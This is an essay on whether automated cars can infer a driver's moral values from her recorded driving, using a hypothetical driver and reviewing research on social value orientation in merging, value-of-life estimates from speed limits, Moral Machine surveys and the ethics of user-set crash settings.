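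Few drivers ever face the choice posed in the better-known surveys, which ask whom a car should hit in an unavoidable crash. Veljko Dubljević, a researcher quoted in AlphaGalileo's *A New Test Can Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions*, points out that accidents often stem from low-stakes decisions, such as going five miles over the speed limit or rolling through a stop sign. Marta makes such decisions every day, and her recordings contain many of them. If these decisions showed how much weight she gives to other people, engineers could learn something about her values from the same data they use to learn her driving style.

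### Risk accepted and risk imposed

When Marta takes a bend too fast on an empty road, she accepts a risk to herself, but squeezing past a cyclist imposes a risk on someone who gains nothing from it and had no say. Many manoeuvres endanger both her and others, and how the risk is split depends on who else is involved. If she tailgates a lorry, she is mostly endangering herself, whereas a motorcyclist in front of her would be in more danger than she is.

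Her weight of 1.43 per unit of closeness, estimated from the ten mornings behind the lorry, doesn't separate risk to her from risk to others. If each unit is half risk to her and half risk to others, any two weights that average 1.43 fit her choices equally well, so she could be entirely selfish, entirely selfless or anything in between.

The explanations predict different choices only when the risk to her differs from the risk to other road users. Suppose she catches up with a cyclist and can either squeeze past at once, which imposes two units of risk on the cyclist and none on her, or wait 5 seconds for room. Her weight on delay is still 0.47 per second.

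| What Marta cares about | Weight on risk to herself | Weight on risk to others | Chance that she waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only her own safety | 2.85 | 0 | 9% |
| Everyone's safety equally | 1.43 | 1.43 | 62% |
| Only other people's safety | 0 | 2.85 | 97% |

A system trained only on the lorry mornings could not choose between these rows, so it could not predict how Marta treats cyclists. Engineers can reduce the problem by separately measuring the burdens a driver imposes on others, as Huang and colleagues did with forced braking. But a car that has to brake hard behind Marta may also run into her, so even the weight she gives to forced braking partly reflects concern for her own safety. Waiting for the cyclist is better evidence of concern for others, although she might wait because she fears prosecution.

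### A weight on the other driver's reward

Social value orientation (SVO) is a psychological measure of how people weigh their own interests against someone else's. It comes from experiments in which people divide money between themselves and a stranger. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) expresses it as a weight on one's own payoff and a weight on the other person's, scaled so that their squares add up to one. This makes the two weights the cosine and sine of a single angle.

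In one common version of the test, a person makes several choices between ways of dividing money, and the researchers calculate the angle from the average amounts:

angle = arctan((average given to the other − 50) / (average kept − 50))

Someone who keeps 80 on average and gives 65 has an angle of arctan(15/30), or 27 degrees. At 0 degrees, a person cares only about their own payoff, and at 45 degrees they care equally about the other person's. The measure has some validity outside the test, since it predicts cooperation in social dilemmas and donations to charity.

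Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (2019), applied the angle to driving:

total reward = cos(angle) × own reward + sin(angle) × other driver's reward

A driver is called egoistic at 0 degrees, prosocial at 45 and altruistic at 90. A driver at −45 degrees is called competitive and counts the other driver's loss as a gain.

Suppose Marta is on the motorway and another driver wants to merge in front of her from a slip road. If she keeps her speed, she loses nothing, but he has to brake and loses 8 seconds. If she drops back, she loses 3 seconds and he loses only 1. The rewards in the table are the seconds lost, with a minus sign.

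| Option | Marta's reward | Other driver's reward | Total at 0° | Total at 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep her speed | 0 | −8 | 0 | −5.7 |
| Drop back | −3 | −1 | −3.0 | −2.8 |

At 0 degrees Marta keeps her speed, and at 45 degrees she drops back. The two options are equally good at about 23 degrees, where she gives each second he loses three sevenths the weight of a second she loses. If she drops back, an observer who assumes these rewards are right can infer that her angle is probably above 23 degrees.

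### Estimating the angle from motion

On a real road, each driver's best plan depends on what the other does. Schwarting and colleagues therefore treated merging as a game and looked for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of plans in which neither driver could do better by changing only their own. They learned the reward functions from recorded traffic through inverse reinforcement learning, using the same exponential rule that gave Marta's weights.

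To estimate a driver's angle, the program calculates the trajectory that the driver would choose at each of many candidate angles and compares it with the observed one. An angle's likelihood falls along a bell curve as the distance between the two trajectories grows. Suppose the trajectory for 0 degrees ends up 6 metres from Marta's actual position, the one for 45 degrees ends up 2 metres away, and the bell curve has a standard deviation of 4 metres. If both angles seemed equally likely beforehand, 45 degrees now has a probability of 73%. The program repeats the estimate as the cars move, so the estimated angle can change during a single merge.

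Schwarting and colleagues tested the method on 92 merges into congested traffic on US Highway 101, taken from the same collection of recordings Huang and colleagues used. They compared four ways of predicting where the cars would go. The table shows the average squared distance between predicted and actual positions, relative to the simplest model.

| Model | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Each driver treats the others as obstacles that keep their lane | 1.000 |
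| Drivers respond to each other, and all are egoistic | 0.947 |
| As above, with the best fixed angle for each interaction | 0.821 |
| As above, with an angle updated during the interaction | 0.753 |

The study's best-known figure is that the last model's squared error is 25% below the baseline. About 5 points of that come from modelling how drivers respond to each other, before adding any concern for others to the model. Squaring also makes the improvement look larger, since the typical error in distance falls by only about 13%. That is still a useful gain for a car that has to decide whether a gap will open.

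*Interaction-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merging Scenario Leveraging Social Psychology* (2023) combines the angle with a second unknown, the driver's personal objectives. This is sensible because a driver who refuses to drop back may care about others but be in a hurry. The program estimates from a driver's motion how cooperative they are likely to be, and merged successfully in all 75 situations taken from recorded motorway traffic.

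### Concern, fear and the rules of the road

The study's results give reasons to doubt that the angle measures how selfish or selfless a driver is. MIT CSAIL's *Predicting people's driving personalities*, an account from the laboratory where Schwarting worked, presents it that way. In one merge, the driver on the main road was egoistic after 2 seconds and refused to make room. By 5 seconds he had become more prosocial and dropped back, and once the other car was in, he closed the gap and was egoistic again. A person's concern for others presumably doesn't rise and fall within a few seconds. Across the 92 merges, letting the angle change gave better predictions than the best fixed angle, which would be odd if the angle were a settled trait.

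The comparison between groups has a similar problem. Schwarting and colleagues found that merging drivers were more competitive than drivers already on the main road (p < .002). But merging drivers soon become main-road drivers themselves. While they are on the slip road, they are running out of lane, which gives them a strong reason to push in. The model's estimate of their character may reflect that pressure instead.

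The angle is also hard to estimate for most of a journey. In a simulation with an altruistic driver whose true angle was 80 degrees, the estimate was inaccurate until the two cars had to negotiate, came close to 80 degrees while they did, and then drifted away again. An estimate of Marta's angle would therefore depend almost entirely on a few merges, and hardly at all on her commuting on an open road.

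Even a steady angle could come from fear. Suppose that keeping her speed in the merging example also exposes Marta to a risk of collision, which she dislikes as much as losing 5 seconds. Dropping back loses her only 3 seconds, so she drops back even if she doesn't care about the other driver. An observer who left out her fear would make the usual omitted-feature error, attributing her choice to kindness and inferring an angle above 23 degrees.

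*A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior from control inputs to decisions* considers this alternative. Its model of a merging driver combines a plan, communication through the car's motion, a belief about what the other driver will do, and a perception of risk. The researchers compared the model with the behaviour of 18 people who had merged in fixed pairs in a simulator. In such a model, a driver can give way because the perceived risk has become too high, even if they place no weight on the other driver's reward.

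Drivers also give way because of rules and courtesy. A driver who stops at a zebra crossing may be obeying the law, and one who lets a single car in at every junction may be following a local custom. The situation can also override any concern a driver has for others. In *I'll Show You the Way*, a simulator experiment, 44% of drivers stopped for a pedestrian when they were finding their own way, but none did when they were following a friend's car. It seems unlikely that they cared less about pedestrians when following, and they were probably trying not to lose the friend.

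This matters if engineers want to give Marta's own car her level of consideration, but not much if a car only has to predict other drivers, which was the researchers' main purpose. Schwarting and colleagues suggest that a user could choose the automated car's angle, or that the car could change it with the situation, becoming more competitive when it merges. An angle estimated from Marta's merges would be a poor basis for that choice if it mostly reflected how much room she had.

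Consistent behaviour across different situations would be better evidence of concern. If Marta gave way more than other drivers at junctions, on slip roads and to cyclists, fear or habit in one of these situations could not explain all of it. But *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) notes that researchers still lack a measure of social preference that works across situations.

### The price of risk

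Economists have used driving to measure the price people put on risk, which they usually express as the value of a statistical life. If each of 100,000 people would pay $20 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $2 million to prevent one expected death, so the value is $2 million. Speed seems a good way to measure this price because driving faster saves time but increases danger.

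A well-known example is Ashenfelter and Greenstone's *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*. In 1987 the US federal government allowed states to raise the speed limit from 55 to 65 mph on rural interstates, but not on urban ones. Some states did so and others didn't. Ashenfelter and Greenstone estimate that the higher limit increased speeds by about 2.5 mph, or 4%, and fatality rates by roughly 35%.

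In the 21 adopting states with complete data, drivers saved about 125,000 hours for each additional death, or around 14 years of travel time spread over very many trips. At the average hourly wage, that time was worth $1.54 million per death in 1997 dollars, with a sampling error of perhaps a third. Since these states accepted the exchange, this figure is an upper limit on the value they placed on a life. The researchers' attempts to estimate the value itself mostly gave lower but very imprecise results.

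This study examined state governments' decisions to raise speed limits, whereas a driver such as Marta chose how fast to go under the new limit. A state that raised its limit accepted a risk on behalf of everyone who used the road, including people who would have preferred the old limit. The calculation also assumes that state governments roughly foresaw the increase in deaths. If they expected a much smaller one, their decision is weak evidence of the value they put on a life.

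The distinction between accepted and imposed risk also matters for individual drivers. Jondrow, Bowes and Levy (1983), in *THE OPTIMAL SPEED LIMIT*, explain that a self-interested driver speeds up until the time gained is no longer worth the extra fuel and risk of an accident to herself. If faster driving also harms others, the best speed for her is higher than the best speed for society.

van Benthem (2015), in *What is the optimal speed limit on freeways?*, put numbers on the difference, using increases in speed limits in the western United States in 1987 and 1996. Raising a limit by 10 mph led people to drive 3 to 4 mph faster and caused 34% to 60% more fatal accidents, along with more air pollution. van Benthem estimates that the costs to society were two to seven times the benefits, although many individual drivers gained. For a driver who considers only her own costs, going faster is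 worthwhile if she values a life at up to $6.0 million. For a planner who counts everyone's costs, higher limits are justified only if the value is at most $0.9 to $2.0 million.

If Marta valued a life at $4 million, driving faster would therefore be good for her and bad for society. But her speed alone doesn't show that she is ignoring other people, because she might instead value every life, including her own, at less than $2 million. Her speed is a single number that depends on at least two unknowns, the price she puts on risk and the weight she gives to others.

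Her beliefs are a third unknown. *The private (unnoticed) welfare cost of highway speeding behavior from time saving misperceptions* describes a "time saving bias" that leads many drivers to overestimate how much time they gain by speeding. Driving at 130 km/h instead of 120 saves only 46 seconds over 20 kilometres.

Such a mistake can look like selfishness. Suppose going faster on one trip saves Marta time worth €1.00, costs her €0.70 in fuel and risk to herself, and costs other people €0.60. She gains €0.30, so she should slow down if she gives other people's costs more than half the weight of her own. If she wrongly believes that the time saved is worth €1.50, she expects to gain €0.80 and will drive fast even if she cares about others as much as about herself.

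### Comparing driving with other measures of altruism

A more direct test would measure people's altruism without using their driving, and check whether the result agrees with the altruism inferred from their driving. *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists both questionnaires and estimates from observed decisions as ways to measure social value orientation, but there is very little evidence that the two measure the same thing.

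The closest test so far is in *Who goes first?* by Kalantari, Yang and colleagues (2023), who knew of no earlier test of whether road users' orientation affects the outcome when they meet. They connected a moving driving simulator to a room where a pedestrian could walk across a projected road. Each of 32 drivers met the same pedestrian 40 times, half the time at a zebra crossing. The car was between 3 and 7 seconds away when the pedestrian heard a signal to step up to the kerb. Driver and pedestrian were both told to imagine that they were late for an important meeting. Both took the money-dividing test afterwards, so that it could not influence their behaviour.

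Over 1,279 crossings, the situation predicted who went first, but the difference between the pedestrian's and driver's angles did not (p = .74). Each additional second before the car arrived multiplied the odds that the pedestrian went first by about 6, and removing the zebra crossing divided those odds by about 160. Pedestrians who were more altruistic than their driver did hesitate slightly longer before crossing, by about a third of a second for a difference of 20 degrees.

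This is evidence that the situation matters far more than character, but it doesn't rule out an effect of character. According to the study's 95% confidence interval, a 20-degree increase in a driver's angle could multiply the odds that the pedestrian went first by anything from a third to just over two. The sample also contained no individualists or competitors. Drivers' average angle was 53 degrees, close to the usual border of 57 between prosocial and altruistic people, and any link between angle and behaviour is hard to find among people so alike. Kalantari and colleagues suggest recruiting people with more extreme angles, but note that such people are less common.

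In *Social values behind the wheel*, Kalantari, Chaudhry and colleagues (2026) surveyed a larger and more varied group of people but did not observe their driving. They gave the same test to 947 drivers in the West Midlands, Athens and Valencia, whose average angles were 28 to 30 degrees. The drivers also looked at pictures of roads and rated how likely they would be to exceed the limit. The researchers examined whether a person's angle changes the influence of other factors on these ratings, not whether prosocial drivers speed less overall. In the West Midlands, drivers who said they often ignored speed limits were less likely to carry this habit over to the pictured roads if they were more prosocial, while in Athens they were more likely to.

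The researchers suggest that prosocial drivers may sometimes keep up with traffic instead of keeping to the speed limit. This is plausible, but they did not measure what drivers thought other people did or expected of them. Some of the differences may also be due to chance, because there were so many combinations of factors and places.

The survey also suggests that yielding may be an unreliable sign of concern for other road users. In the West Midlands and Athens, drivers who said they helped others to overtake and let pedestrians cross, even when they had priority, also reported a higher likelihood of speeding. An angle estimated from how Marta yields might therefore be a bad guide to how she trades speed against other people's safety.

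Other studies use questionnaires to measure both drivers' traits and their driving, so people who like to describe themselves as kind may do so in both sets of answers. *Assessing Risky Driving Behaviours of Chinese Drivers Aged 55–65 Years* measures altruism with statements such as "I try to help others who are in difficulty", and counts slowing down in bad weather as prosocial driving, although it also protects the driver. Wang, Zhang and Sun (2023), in *Effects of personality traits on bus drivers’ prosocial and aggressive behaviours*, surveyed 310 bus drivers and found that anger and disregard for rules were linked to prosocial driving through the perception of risk. Men who perceived more risk reported more considerate driving, which again suggests that driving that seems considerate may be motivated by caution.

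There is even less evidence on moral judgement. Dubljević and his co-workers asked 274 people with advanced degrees in philosophy to judge drivers' decisions in everyday traffic scenarios. Utilitarians, who judge actions by their results, reached the same conclusions as philosophers who put rules or character first. The study didn't examine how the philosophers themselves drove. If ordinary drivers agree as widely, Marta and Jonas would probably give the same answers, so differences in moral judgement can't explain much of the difference in their driving.

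The missing study would record the same people in many merges, crossings and overtaking manoeuvres, and separately measure their altruism and their judgement of those situations. It would compare drivers in the same role and similar traffic, and include selfish people as well as kind ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .2, it would need about 190 drivers, six times as many as Kalantari and colleagues had in their simulator. Even a correlation of that size would account for only 4% of the variation between drivers, far too little for Marta's car to infer from her driving how much she cares about the person on the slip road.

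## Whether observed driving can replace stated moral preferences

If Marta's driving reveals so little about her concern for the person on the slip road, engineers could ask her what she thinks is right. Most research on the ethics of automated cars does ask people, usually about crashes in which somebody has to die. But the answers are also flawed, which makes it tempting to go back to the recordings and treat what people do on the road as their real moral view.

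### Answers that change with the question

The best-known survey is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in 2016. Visitors see 13 imaginary crashes and choose which of two groups an automated car should kill in each. According to *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024), 2.3 million people made almost 40 million such decisions. From these, the researchers calculated how much each of nine characteristics changed a group's chance of being spared. Being human instead of a pet raised the chance by 58 percentage points, being the larger group by 51, and being young instead of old by 49. Being on foot instead of in the car raised it by only 10.

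Visitors could not answer that a characteristic such as age should make no difference. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added that option in a survey of 2,352 people in the US and Britain, and again in a survey of 843 Americans.

| The car should save | Only two options | With an equality option, first survey | With an equality option, second survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children rather than elderly people | 96.1% | 22.2% | 38.8% |
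| More lives rather than fewer | 99.6% | 60.0% | 81.6% |

Nearly everyone who did not choose these answers chose equal treatment. The preference for children, which had seemed almost universal, became a minority view. It recovered somewhat in the second survey, probably because of the wording. In the first survey, the equality option was the only one that didn't contain the word "kill", so some people may have thought that nobody would die.

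Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, who ran the Moral Machine, make this point about wording in their *Reply to* Bigman and Gray. They add that 585,531 visitors had also used sliders to show how much each characteristic should count, where the middle position meant equal treatment. The strong preferences for saving humans, larger groups, young people and law-abiding pedestrians also appeared in the slider responses. But each slider started at a position calculated from the visitor's earlier decisions, and Paulo and colleagues suspect that people don't like to contradict themselves.

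The moral preferences people state can vary with how a scenario is illustrated, as well as how it is worded. In *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) presented traffic scenarios to 204 students, using schematic drawings for about half the students and 3D animations for the rest. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how relevant various considerations were to what the car should do. In low-risk scenarios, avoiding damage to the car scored 3.81 with drawings and 3.11 with animations. In high-risk scenarios, a pedestrian's responsibility for the danger scored 3.12 with drawings and 3.55 with animations. The researchers recruited the two groups about a year apart, so the format may not fully explain these differences.

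People's stated preferences may depend most on whom they have in mind. In *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022) asked 186 people in Britain which crash program they would want in their own car. About 23% chose one that always saves the occupants. When the same people imagined a young family member who often rode in the car, 57% chose it. When they imagined one who was often a pedestrian, the share who wanted the car to save pedestrians rose from 23% to half.

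### Approving of one car and buying another

People's approval of a car also differs from their willingness to own it. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys in the US. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved, since only 23% of participants in another survey approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

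The researchers then asked 259 people to imagine riding with someone else, such as a family member. Participants still rated the sacrifice as moral on average. But on a scale up to 100, their median likelihood of buying a car that would make that sacrifice was 19, compared with 50 for a car that would always protect its passengers. In the last survey, participants said they would be less likely to buy a car if the government required cars to minimise deaths. Their median likelihood was 21 with the requirement and 59 without it.

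These results make a good case for observing people instead of asking them. Marta can claim in a survey that she would die for ten strangers without risking anything. When she waits behind a cyclist, she gives up some of her time, and her choice doesn't depend on how a researcher phrased a question. She also makes such choices many times a week, whereas a survey collects a handful in a few minutes.

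*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) quotes a proposal by Stuart Russell and co-workers that a system could learn values by observing how a roughly rational person behaves. In a car, inverse reinforcement learning would do this, and the weights it learned for harm to other people would replace the survey answers.

Awad and colleagues replied in 2020 that "actual consumer choices cannot yet be recorded." Anyone who wants to settle the ethics of self-driving cars before they go on sale can only ask about hypothetical choices. Some drivers can now choose between aggressive and cautious settings, but these concern speed and lane changes, not whom the car should hit.

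The purchases in Bonnefon's surveys were hypothetical too, so the difference between 50 and 19 is between two kinds of survey answer. It doesn't show that people's behaviour reveals their preferences more truthfully than their words do. The two answers don't contradict each other, either. Suppose that everyone faces one emergency as a passenger and one as a pedestrian. An impartial car exposes its passenger to a risk of 2 in a million, while a selfish car protects its passenger but exposes the pedestrian to a risk of 5 in a million. The table shows Marta's total risk, in chances per million.

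| | Everyone else's car is impartial | Everyone else's car is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Marta's car is impartial | 2 | 7 |
| Marta's car is selfish | 0 | 5 |

Marta is safer in a selfish car, whatever other people buy. But if everyone buys one, everyone's risk is 5 instead of 2. She can therefore, without contradiction, buy a selfish car and believe that all cars ought to be impartial. An observer who inferred her moral view from her purchase would get it wrong.

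Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, for which regulation is the usual remedy. But their participants mostly opposed such regulation, and the researchers fear that regulation could lead to more deaths by delaying the adoption of safer cars. They also warn that opinion may change, because they measured it at the very beginning of a public debate.

### What ordinary driving leaves out

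Recordings of driving can't replace most of the questions in these surveys. The recordings contain so few collisions that Huang and colleagues had to set the weight on collisions by hand. A choice between two collisions is rarer still, and Marta could drive her whole life without facing one.

Engineers could try to calculate her answer from smaller risks. Suppose she squeezes past a cyclist to save 5 seconds, giving the cyclist a 1 in 10 million chance of dying. If her choice is taken literally, she accepts one death for every 50 million seconds saved, which values a stranger's life at about 19 months of her time. Hardly anyone would say this describes her values. She probably noticed a narrow gap and never thought about the chance of killing someone. The calculation also assumes that she would treat a certain death as ten million times as bad as this small risk, and no recording of her driving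 can confirm that.

Much of a driver's behaviour comes from habit, concern for her own safety, or mistakes that look like preferences. Recording more of her driving would not turn these into moral judgements.

A recording also leaves out intentions. Dubljević and his co-workers at North Carolina State University use the Agent Deed Consequence model of moral judgement. In this model, according to AlphaGalileo, people consider the person's character or intent, the action and its outcome. If Marta runs a red light, a camera can capture the action and whether anyone got hurt, but not whether she was impatient, distracted or taking a sick child to hospital. Most people would judge these cases differently.

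Observed driving also leaves out the preferences of the people who bear the risk. Marta's recording contains a pedestrian's position and speed, so the fitting can estimate how much she minds getting close to him, but not how much he minds it. Recording every driver in the country wouldn't solve this, because children and many elderly or disabled people don't drive. A survey can at least include them, or ask a driver to imagine being on foot. The answers about family members suggest that this change of viewpoint makes a large difference.

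### Doing, approving and justifying

People sometimes reject a preference that researchers have inferred from their own choices. In the Moral Machine, characters of high social status were 35 percentage points more likely to be spared than characters of low status. But when visitors could set a slider for status directly, most often they chose to treat both groups equally. Awad and colleagues think that the decisions may reveal a hidden bias, and that people would be unhappy if a car acted on it. Software that learned only from the decisions would have learned the bias. Marta, who may believe that nobody ought to tailgate, could object in the same way to a car that learned its ethics from how she drives to work.

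Even a preference that a driver fully endorses is only a fact about her. Kim and colleagues point out that "values" can mean what people want or what is right. Observation can establish what people want, but inferring what is right from what they want is the naturalistic fallacy, the attempt to derive an "ought" from an "is". If few people are honest, for example, it doesn't follow that dishonesty is ethical. An engineer could complete the argument by adding the premise that machines ought to reflect the values people show in their behaviour, but Kim and colleagues reject this premise because people regularly behave badly.

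Kim and colleagues use the example of a robotic wheelchair to show where ethical judgement comes in. The wheelchair learned to keep to the right by observing pedestrians, but they write that it might have become a "demon wheelchair" if it had learned in a jostling New York crowd. It behaved well because the people it observed behaved well. In the same way, an engineer who removes Marta's tailgating from the training data is applying their own moral principle, which Kim and colleagues would want the engineer to state and justify.

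The same argument applies to surveys, since an opinion is also only a fact about the person who holds it. The philosopher John Harris compares the Moral Machine to finding out whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they would prefer. Paulo and colleagues reply that majorities can be wrong, but so can moral philosophers, whose intuitions have not turned out to be more reliable than other people's. They conclude that lawmakers should know what the public thinks, provided that researchers measure it carefully.

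In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) propose that policymakers look for a position that fits together public attitudes, people's behaviour and competing ethical principles, revising each in the light of the others. Policymakers would give public attitudes more weight where reasonable people disagree, but would disregard a preference for saving one's own ethnic group, however common it was.

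The most sensible role for recorded driving in moral questions seems to be exposing conflicts between what people say and how they drive, without deciding them. If most people say that drivers should leave cyclists plenty of room, but recordings show that they seldom do, either the principle is too demanding or the driving is bad. To find out which, we have to ask people for their reasons and assess those reasons.

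### Dilemmas in a simulator

Some methods combine features of surveys and recordings. In a virtual-reality experiment, participants see a crash coming and must react quickly rather than deliberate over a diagram. But nobody gets hurt, so their choice still has no real consequences for them.

Takaguchi and colleagues list 13 studies of how people want cars to respond in a crash. Four used virtual reality and one used a driving simulator, and in all five the dominant preference was to save the most lives. Most of the written surveys had the same result, although some found more support for pedestrians when the numbers were equal or small. This agreement is reassuring, but it covers only the most common answer, and the strength of that preference may still depend on the method. Gros and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more likely to endorse sacrificing one person to save several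 when they were in virtual reality than when they only observed the situation.

Even if the two methods agreed completely, this would not show that ordinary driving reveals the same preference. The simulator makes participants choose whether to swerve to save five virtual pedestrians, and their commute doesn't present that choice. The simulator could help with a different problem. A driver who swerves by reflex may well regret it, and researchers can ask participants afterwards whether they approve of what they did.

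### Sharing risk in normal traffic

*The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2022) describes a German survey about situations much closer to Marta's driving. Participants saw an automated car travelling between two other vehicles and moved it left or right in 99 steps. Moving the car closer to one vehicle made it more likely to hit that vehicle, and any collision would kill everyone involved. The middle position had the lowest total risk of a crash.

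Suppose Marta is in the automated car, with five people in the car on her left and one in the car on her right. In the middle, the chance of hitting each car is 1 in a billion. If moving right raises the chance of hitting the right-hand car by a factor of 1.73 and lowers the chance of hitting the left-hand car by the same factor, the chances become 1.73 and 0.58 in a billion. By moving right, Marta accepts an increase in her own risk from 2 to 2.3 in a billion, while the expected number of deaths among the other six people falls from 6 to 4.6 per billion trips.

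On average, participants moved over by about two of the 99 steps for each additional person in the fuller car. The shift was almost the same whether the automated car was empty or participants imagined themselves inside it. Krügel and Uhl conclude that people are more altruistic about small risks than about certain death, so the social dilemma may be less serious in normal traffic.

That conclusion is too optimistic, because the participants decided where the car should drive, not which car they would buy. Bonnefon's participants also approved of sacrifice when they imagined themselves in the car, and became selfish only when the researchers asked about buying one. To test whether the dilemma shrinks, researchers would have to let people choose between a car that moves over and one that stays in the middle.

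The sample is another limitation. Only the 1,807 of 4,104 people who answered both control questions correctly could take part. In scenarios where the automated car was empty, participants who solved a short reasoning puzzle gave more weight to the number of passengers. The result may therefore describe people comfortable with this kind of calculation better than it describes the public.

The survey has one advantage over crash dilemmas: cars can record the behaviour it asks about. Marta's recordings show her position between a lorry and a cyclist, so researchers could ask her where a car ought to drive and compare her answer with where she drives. They couldn't test the effect of passenger numbers this way, because she seldom knows how many people are in the next car. But they could directly measure the gap between her moral view and her behaviour around cyclists, pedestrians and lorries.

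Dubljević and his co-workers also study everyday decisions. They built seven scenarios in virtual reality, including one in which a parent decides whether to disobey a traffic signal to get a child to school on time (NC State University, 2023). Participants watch and judge the driver instead of driving themselves, so the method collects moral judgements about the kind of choice Marta actually makes. Philosophers from rival schools later agreed, and Dubljević takes this to mean that the findings can be generalised. That is a lot to infer from such a specialised group, and he plans to test other people next.

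### Who should set the balance

Better measurements would not settle whose preference the car should follow. In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) imagine a control that lets passengers choose how much their own lives count compared with other people's. The car protects its passengers at the egoistic end, protects everyone else at the altruistic end, and treats all lives equally in the middle.

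With a continuous knob, the two weights add up to 1. Suppose Marta sets 0.6 for herself and 0.4 for a pedestrian. If swerving has a 50% chance of killing her, its weighted risk is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. If staying on course has a 90% chance of killing the pedestrian, its weighted risk is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 70%, the weighted risk of staying on course would be 0.28, and the car would not swerve, even though her risk is lower than his.

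Extreme settings give results that are hard to defend. If Marta gives her own life a weight of 0.95, the car will kill a pedestrian to spare her a 10% risk of death, because the pedestrian's certain death counts for 0.05 and her risk counts for 0.095 (10% of 0.95). Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be legal and leave each legal system to decide how much selfishness to allow. They also expect selfish settings to raise insurance premiums.

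A car that learned moral weights from Marta's driving would have such a knob, but software would set it without telling her. Her driving on the ten mornings behind the lorry is consistent with every position of the knob, because it doesn't separate risk to her from risk to others. Contissa and colleagues argue that the knob makes users responsible for ethical choices that manufacturers would otherwise make. This argument is much weaker if the car sets the knob from Marta's old habits, since she never made the choice.

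The alternative is one mandatory setting for all cars. As Contissa and colleagues summarise it, Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that personal settings lead to outcomes society doesn't want, and that a mandatory setting that minimises harm is in everyone's considered interest. The example with the selfish and impartial cars supports their argument, since each buyer's best choice makes everybody less safe.

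Takaguchi and colleagues defend personal settings because more people might then buy automated cars, which they expect to be safer than human drivers. In their British sample, 74% said they were likely to buy one when asked without reference to a crash program, but only 47% did when told that all cars had to protect their occupants. Japanese participants preferred to save pedestrians, yet the share likely to buy fell from 82% to 60% when all cars had to do so. The researchers didn't ask how likely people were to buy a car that offered a choice. They inferred this from hypothetical answers about each program.

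The case for a common rule seems stronger for risks to people outside the car. A pedestrian can't see which setting an approaching car is using and gains nothing from its owner's freedom to choose. Krügel and Uhl suggest that such a rule could be based on the judgements of a representative sample of the population. That would give non-drivers a say, which they would not have if cars learned only from drivers.

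### Speed profiles and speed limits

Written rules are another source of moral limits. Van Otterlo (2018), in *Gatekeeping Algorithms with Human Ethical Bias*, looks for ways to make algorithms in libraries and archives obey the values in those professions' codes of ethics. Private drivers have no professional code, but traffic law already settles some conflicts between a driver's wishes and other people's safety.

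Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, requires constant supervision despite its name. On 16 October 2025, Tesla reintroduced a speed profile called "Mad Max", which Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation* traces to a 2018 test version. SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention* quotes the release note, which describes "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than HURRY", another profile. Tesla promoted Mad Max on social media for drivers who were running late, according to EVXL's *NHTSA Investigates Tesla’s ‘Mad Max’ FSD Mode After Drivers Report Routine Speeding* (2025).

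Drivers soon reported that cars using the Mad Max profile exceeded speed limits. About a week after the release, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, asked Tesla for information. EVMagz quotes the agency as saying that the person behind the wheel is "fully responsible" for driving the car and obeying traffic law. NHTSA was already investigating 2.9 million Teslas with the system after 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes, but that investigation began before the release, so its figures are not evidence about Mad Max. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, classed the profile in its AI incident monitor as a hazard that could plausibly cause harm, not as an incident that had already caused it.

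Tesla's drivers select a profile by name rather than having the car infer one from their driving. A learned style could cause the same problem less visibly. If Marta usually drives at 130 km/h where the limit is 120, a car that copies her will speed too, even though she never selected the Mad Max profile. It would be unreasonable to hold her fully responsible for a habit she may not know the car has learned. At the least, the car should tell her which of her habits it proposes to copy.

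Drivers may also lose the ability to cap how far the car exceeds the speed limit. In a complaint to the regulator, reproduced in vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11695916* (2025), one owner wrote that a new version had removed this setting from its Standard profile, and that the car often sped on highways as a result. This is a single unverified complaint, but the setting matters a great deal if the driver is legally responsible.

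The simplest solution is for the planner to discard every trajectory that breaks the law, such as by speeding or running a red light, and then use Marta's learned weights to choose among the rest. This would remove the clearest violations, but it doesn't settle every moral question, because Marta can cut in on someone or pass a pedestrian uncomfortably close without breaking a precise rule. Kim and colleagues make a similar objection to using ethical rules only as constraints on learning. A machine that still learns moral norms from behaviour within those constraints again treats what people do as what they ought to do.

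Traffic law isn't a complete moral standard either. Paulo and colleagues stress that some laws are immoral, others are morally neutral, and democracies can change them. They use this to defend surveys, since public opinion can give lawmakers a reason to change a rule. Widespread speeding could also be a reason to review a speed limit, but a manufacturer shouldn't decide to change it by letting its cars copy drivers who speed.

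### Prediction, comfort and moral guidance

Whether recorded driving can replace stated moral preferences depends on what engineers use it for. It is better than a driver's moral opinions for predicting what she will do next, because her reasons aren't needed to forecast whether she will let another car merge. If she believes in giving way but never does, a forecast based on her recorded driving is safer. Recorded driving predicts poorly only in situations unlike those in the data, such as an unavoidable crash.

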